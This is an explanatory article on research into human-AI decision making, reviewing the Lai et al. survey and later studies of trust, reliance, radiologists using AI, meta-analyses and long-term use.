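Many of the questionnaires are home-made and unpublished, and researchers often alter existing ones. Vereschak and colleagues counted 21 different questionnaires in the 32 papers that used one with several questions. In 19 of these papers, researchers had altered an existing questionnaire, sometimes by dropping questions, and eight of the 19 did not report what they had changed. Vereschak and colleagues found no sign that anyone had validated the altered versions. Another 24 papers used a single question, which is quick to answer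 but may not capture something with several components.

The example of A and B illustrates the weakness of the behavioural measures. Of 25 papers that used them, only four took account of whether the AI's advice was right. Vereschak and colleagues recommend calling them "trust-related behavioral measures", so that readers don't mistake them for trust itself. Even their own paper uses terms inconsistently. When they describe the measures, "compliance" means following a recommendation and "reliance" means asking for one, but their earlier section on definitions reverses these meanings.

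### Choosing what to measure

Even with better measures of trust, researchers would still have to decide whether to measure trust at all. Lai and colleagues write of objective and subjective measures, "We do not claim the superiority of either." They ask researchers to state what they want to learn and then justify a measure that captures it. Buçinca and colleagues similarly hold that ratings of trust and preference should complement measures of performance, not replace them. For example, a hospital deciding whether a tool reduces missed diagnoses needs to count missed diagnoses, but if it wants to know why doctors have stopped opening the tool, measuring their frustration may be more useful.

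The studies measure frustration relatively rarely. The preprint's table lists 27 works under accuracy, 17 under time taken, and 12 under all measures of satisfaction with the task and mental effort combined. Lai and colleagues think this suggests that researchers value good outcomes above decision-makers' experience. They acknowledge that speed does not matter for every task, and that an AI working alone will always be faster than one working with a person.

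Lai and colleagues recommend that researchers develop common measures, but warn that widely accepted measures can shape what a field achieves. If every team reported only accuracy, for example, designers would have little reason to build a system that made a caseworker's job more bearable. They therefore call common measures "value-laden choices" and want researchers to keep asking whether the measures capture what matters to society, including to people who never use the system but are affected by its decisions.

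## How later researchers have used and tested the survey

At the end of *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai and colleagues call on researchers to repeat one another's experiments, pool the results in meta-analyses and develop theories that could explain contradictory findings, as psychologists do. This requires researchers to explain their design choices and share their materials, so Lai and colleagues point to a proposal by Sperrle and colleagues for a checklist for designing studies and a template for reporting them.

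Lai and colleagues also call for shared frameworks for describing tasks, assistance and measures, and for closer collaboration between AI and human-computer interaction researchers. They want AI researchers to base their choice of techniques to develop partly on findings about what people need.

### Citations and actual use

In April 2026 Crossref, which registers identifiers for academic publications, listed 140 citations of the FAccT version. The total for the survey is probably higher, because Crossref counts only references that publishers have registered and that match this version. Google Scholar usually gives higher counts because it also searches preprints and theses and tries to combine versions of the same work. It is sometimes hard to tell which version a reference means. *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors,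 Chen and Tan, with the survey, cites it with the preprint's subtitle but the FAccT paper's conference and year.

Some papers cite the survey only as background. Chen and colleagues cite it for the claim that researchers are increasingly interested in AI assistance. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) cites a 2021 work by Lai and colleagues, apparently the survey's preprint, for the claim that AI is widely used to support decisions, though the survey did not measure how widely AI is used.

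Schaschek, Spatscheck and Winkelmann (2024) used the survey much more fully in *For Those About to Rely*, which classifies 55 experiments on reliance. Their supplementary material repeats the survey's three inclusion criteria almost word for word, without citing it at that point. It also repeats the exclusion of games, but four of their experiments have a gaming context. Lai and colleagues also included some games despite this criterion.

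Schaschek and colleagues also cite the survey as one of seven works from which they drew their first set of categories. After four rounds of revision, they had 18 dimensions. Three resemble the survey's task dimensions, since they cover the stakes, whether the question has an objective answer, and participants' knowledge of the subject. None of the 18 corresponds to the distinction between emulation and discovery. Because the researchers drew on so many sources and revised so much, their work shows that the survey was a useful starting point but does not show that its categories are the right ones.

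### Whether participants could have known the best choice

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, presented at CHI in 2025, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) examined 46 of the studies Lai and colleagues had surveyed and asked whether the experiments could support the studies' conclusions. Seven of the studies dealt only with perceptions or matters of taste. In the other 39, researchers had found fault with people's decisions, for example by reporting over-reliance.

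Only ten of the 39 papers gave participants enough information to work out the best decision, and three of those did so only in some versions of the experiment. Twenty-five did not, and the other four were unclear on this point.

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a perfectly rational person, with only the information participants had, could have identified the best choice, though they do not expect participants to be perfectly rational. If such a person could not, researchers cannot tell a bad decision from a reasonable guess about what the experiment required.

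Their main example is an imaginary experiment in which people use an AI's advice to decide whether to book a flight. Participants earn or lose points as follows:

| | Flight on time | Flight delayed |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Don't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If *p* is the chance of a delay, the expected score for booking is 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 0.5 − 1.5*p*. For not booking, it is −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p*, or −0.5 + 1.3*p*. Booking is better when *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%.

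At a 40% chance of delay, a participant should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time. If it does leave on time, a researcher who judges answers by what happened will record the correct choice as a mistake. In a simpler version of the example, both kinds of mistake are penalized equally, so the cut-off is 50% and the participant should book. Nobody could tell which answer was right without knowing the scores.

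Participants also need a way to estimate the chance of a delay. Suppose they know only that the AI is right 80% of the time, for both late and on-time flights. The AI then predicts that a flight will be late. If 10 in 100 flights are late, the AI correctly flags 8 of them but wrongly flags 18 of the 90 on-time ones. A flagged flight then has an 8 in 26 chance of being late, or about 31%, and participants should book it despite the warning. If half of all flights are late, the chance is 80% and they should not book it. A researcher who never told participants how common delays were might label some of these bookings under-reliance even though they were the best choice.

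When participants have the information they need, researchers can start to find out why they make mistakes. Participants might begin with a false idea of how often flights are late, misread the display, adjust their beliefs too little, or judge the chance of a delay correctly and still choose badly. These problems call for different remedies, and better graphics, for instance, would help only with misreading.

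Hullman and colleagues found other mismatches between what participants knew and how researchers judged them. Only seven of the 39 studies clearly used the same scoring rule to pay participants and to analyse their answers, and at least 14 paid a flat rate. Some researchers told participants the model's accuracy on one set of cases, then showed them cases on which its accuracy differed.

Hullman and colleagues go further than the survey's call for common frameworks by providing a test that an experiment can fail. Common frameworks would help researchers describe experiments in the same terms, but two well-described experiments can still be impossible to compare if participants in each had to guess the goal.

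The test does not apply to studies of taste, emotion or perceived fairness, or to exploratory research into what people value. It also does not invalidate simpler findings. If people randomly assigned to receive AI advice are more accurate than those without it, researchers can conclude that the advice helped, but not that the people without it decided badly.

The survey's figures are somewhat uncertain because two authors divided the 46 studies between them and discussed the difficult ones, leaving many to a single person's judgment. They published their coding, so others can check it.

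The standard is also hard to apply to experts, who bring knowledge that researchers could hardly write down. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating the person's initial judgement as part of the available information, then assessing how well they choose between that judgement and the AI's. This usually requires people to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

### Radiologists who disagreed with the AI

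*Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* describes an experiment with this structure and addresses the survey's criticism that researchers seldom study experts. Chen and colleagues recruited eight practising radiologists from the United States, Turkey and Italy to look for prostate cancer in MRI scans. In the first part, each radiologist judged 75 cases alone, then saw a deep learning model's prediction and any suspicious areas it had marked before giving a final answer. Biopsy results supplied the ground truth.

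At least 30 days later, the radiologists saw figures comparing their accuracy with the AI's. They then judged 100 cases, 50 of them repeats, with the AI's prediction visible from the start.

| Average accuracy | Radiologists alone | Radiologists with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part, 75 cases | 63.2% | 66.2% | 69.3% |
| Second part, 100 cases | – | 69.6% | 76.0% |
| The 50 repeated cases | 62.5% | 65.7%, then 64.7% | 70.0% |

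The AI helped, but the radiologists would have done better on average by always accepting its prediction. Scores were probably higher in the second part because the new cases were easier, as accuracy on the repeated cases hardly changed. Chen and colleagues changed both the feedback and the timing of the prediction, so they cannot separate the two effects.

In the first part, the radiologists initially disagreed with the AI 181 times and switched to its answer only 37 times, or 20%. By Schemmer and colleagues' measures, the study's counts give a relative AI reliance of 27%, because the radiologists switched in 29 of the 109 cases where the AI was right, and a relative self-reliance of 89%, because they kept their own answer in 64 of the 72 cases where it was wrong. If they had chosen the right answer in every disagreement, their accuracy would have been 81%.

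Accuracy treats a missed cancer and a false alarm as equally bad, though, and a radiologist may reasonably disagree. Chen and colleagues note that radiologists tend to be cautious about missing suspicious cases. This could in principle make their resistance to the AI sensible, but the counts suggest otherwise:

- **The radiologist saw cancer and the AI did not.** Radiologists kept their answer in 79 of these cases, catching 16 cancers and raising 63 false alarms. This was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at least 3.9 times as bad as a false alarm.
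- **The AI saw cancer and the radiologist did not.** Radiologists kept their answer in 65 of these cases, avoiding 48 false alarms and missing 17 cancers. This was worthwhile only if missing a cancer is at most 2.8 times as bad.

No single view of the costs justifies both. The eight radiologists may have weighed the costs differently, and the numbers are small, but caution alone does not seem to explain why they rejected so much good advice.

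The radiologists' exit survey answers also fit the distinction between trust and reliance. Their average trust in the AI fell from 3 out of 5 after the first part to 2.5 after the second, although Chen and colleagues found that they followed the AI more when they saw its prediction from the start.

Chen and colleagues are more hopeful about groups. In the first part, a majority vote of the eight radiologists with AI help was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for the AI alone. But in the second part, the vote was right 75.0% of the time and the AI 76.0%. Having eight radiologists read every scan would also be expensive.

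### Pooling the results of many experiments

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Unlike the survey, it pooled the effect sizes of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

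The average hides that the combination tended to do better than either alone where people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI where the AI outperformed people. This supports adding the relative performance of people and AI to the survey's four task dimensions. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and significantly better results in content-creation tasks, which the survey excluded.

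Newer medical studies show much the same pattern with experts. Consultant360's *Multinational Study* summarises a prostate MRI experiment with 61 radiologists from 17 countries. AI help raised the share of significant cancers they detected from 94.3% to 96.8%, and the share of patients they correctly cleared from 46.7% to 50.1%. Less expert radiologists gained more, but the AI alone still outperformed the radiologists who used it. Because this experiment had many more participants than Chen and colleagues' did, it is better evidence that the pattern extends beyond a few doctors.

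*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) tested radiologists supported by a model and also the reverse, a model supported by radiologists. The 11 radiologists scored 69.8% on a balanced measure of accuracy without help and 74.3% with the model's support. The model scored 82.4% alone and 84.1% with the radiologists' support. That 1.7-point gain is small compared with the uncertainty in the model's unaided score (95% confidence interval 77.4% to 87.4%). If the gain holds up, the most accurate arrangement would fall outside the survey's definition of human-AI decision making, because the person would advise and the AI would decide.

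### Long series of trials and long-term use

Zhang and colleagues worry that long series of decisions may make participants complacent. Pooling experiments in a meta-analysis would not remove this bias if most of the experiments share it. Zhang and colleagues compared study designs in an experiment and found signs that common designs encourage over-reliance. They describe this as a first step and say that researchers still need to find out how much over-reliance comes from study design and how much from more basic problems in how people use AI.

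The series format is still common. Of the 55 experiments that Schaschek and colleagues classified, 47 had participants make several decisions. In 28, participants got no introduction to the AI, and in 40 they got no feedback.

Researchers also learn little about how people change over months of use when participants make all their decisions in one sitting. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them medical. Only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

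They propose measuring four effects. Suppose a group of doctors diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly without AI. They get 80 right when they first use it, 76 after a year of use, and 66 if their hospital then takes it away. Suppose also that doctors who never use the AI stay at 70.

| Effect | Comparison | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | First use against never using it | 80 − 70 = +10 |
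| Habituation | Long use against first use | 76 − 80 = −4 |
| Global | Long use against never using it | 76 − 70 = +6 |
| Skilling | Losing it after long use against never having had it | 66 − 70 = −4 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. A short experiment would mostly capture the immediate effect of +10 and make the AI look more useful than it would be after a year. It would also miss the loss of skill.

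Wang and Baiocchi would estimate all four by randomly assigning some people to use the AI throughout, others never to use it, and the rest to either start or stop using it at different times. Biases arise when researchers randomise AI help case by case, because a doctor who used the AI on one patient may treat the next differently. This design removed those biases in simulations, though it gives less precise estimates.

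### Newer experiments and chatbots

Recent reviews give little sign that researchers have resolved the main problems raised in the survey. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices and seven simulated the AI, although most date from 2023 to 2025. Attempts to improve appropriate reliance had positive effects in seven studies, negative effects in five and no clear effect in six.

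Their review cannot show how common it has become to measure appropriate reliance objectively, because it included only studies that did. Hullman and colleagues' sample ends in 2021, so it cannot show whether newer experiments give participants better information.

Some of the survey's categories clearly suit current AI systems such as chatbots. When a doctor asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, for example, researchers can still classify the decision by its stakes and measure the doctor's accuracy, speed and frustration. The survey's categories for natural language explanations and user control also apply.

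The survey's distinction between a prediction and information about it fits chatbots less well. A chatbot may give a diagnosis, reasons, a warning and two alternatives in one answer. The reasons it gives may not describe how it reached the diagnosis, so they may not be explanations in the survey's sense. Doctors also choose what to ask and can question the answer, so two participants with the same patient may receive different advice. In the hotel review experiment, by contrast, everyone in the same condition who judged the same review saw the same help.

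Over-reliance is also harder to count when an answer contains several statements. If four of five statements are correct and the doctor acts on three, researchers have to judge each statement separately and decide which ones affected the decision. Wang and Baiocchi limit their method to algorithms that recommend a single action. They acknowledge that this excludes many uses of language models, though they expect the ideas behind the method to apply to those uses too.

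Many people also use chatbots to draft text, and the draft may contain the decision. When a caseworker asks a chatbot for a report on a family and edits the result, the recommendation is partly the chatbot's, even if nobody asked it for a prediction. The survey covers assisted decisions but not co-creation, so researchers applying its criteria would have to decide which this is.
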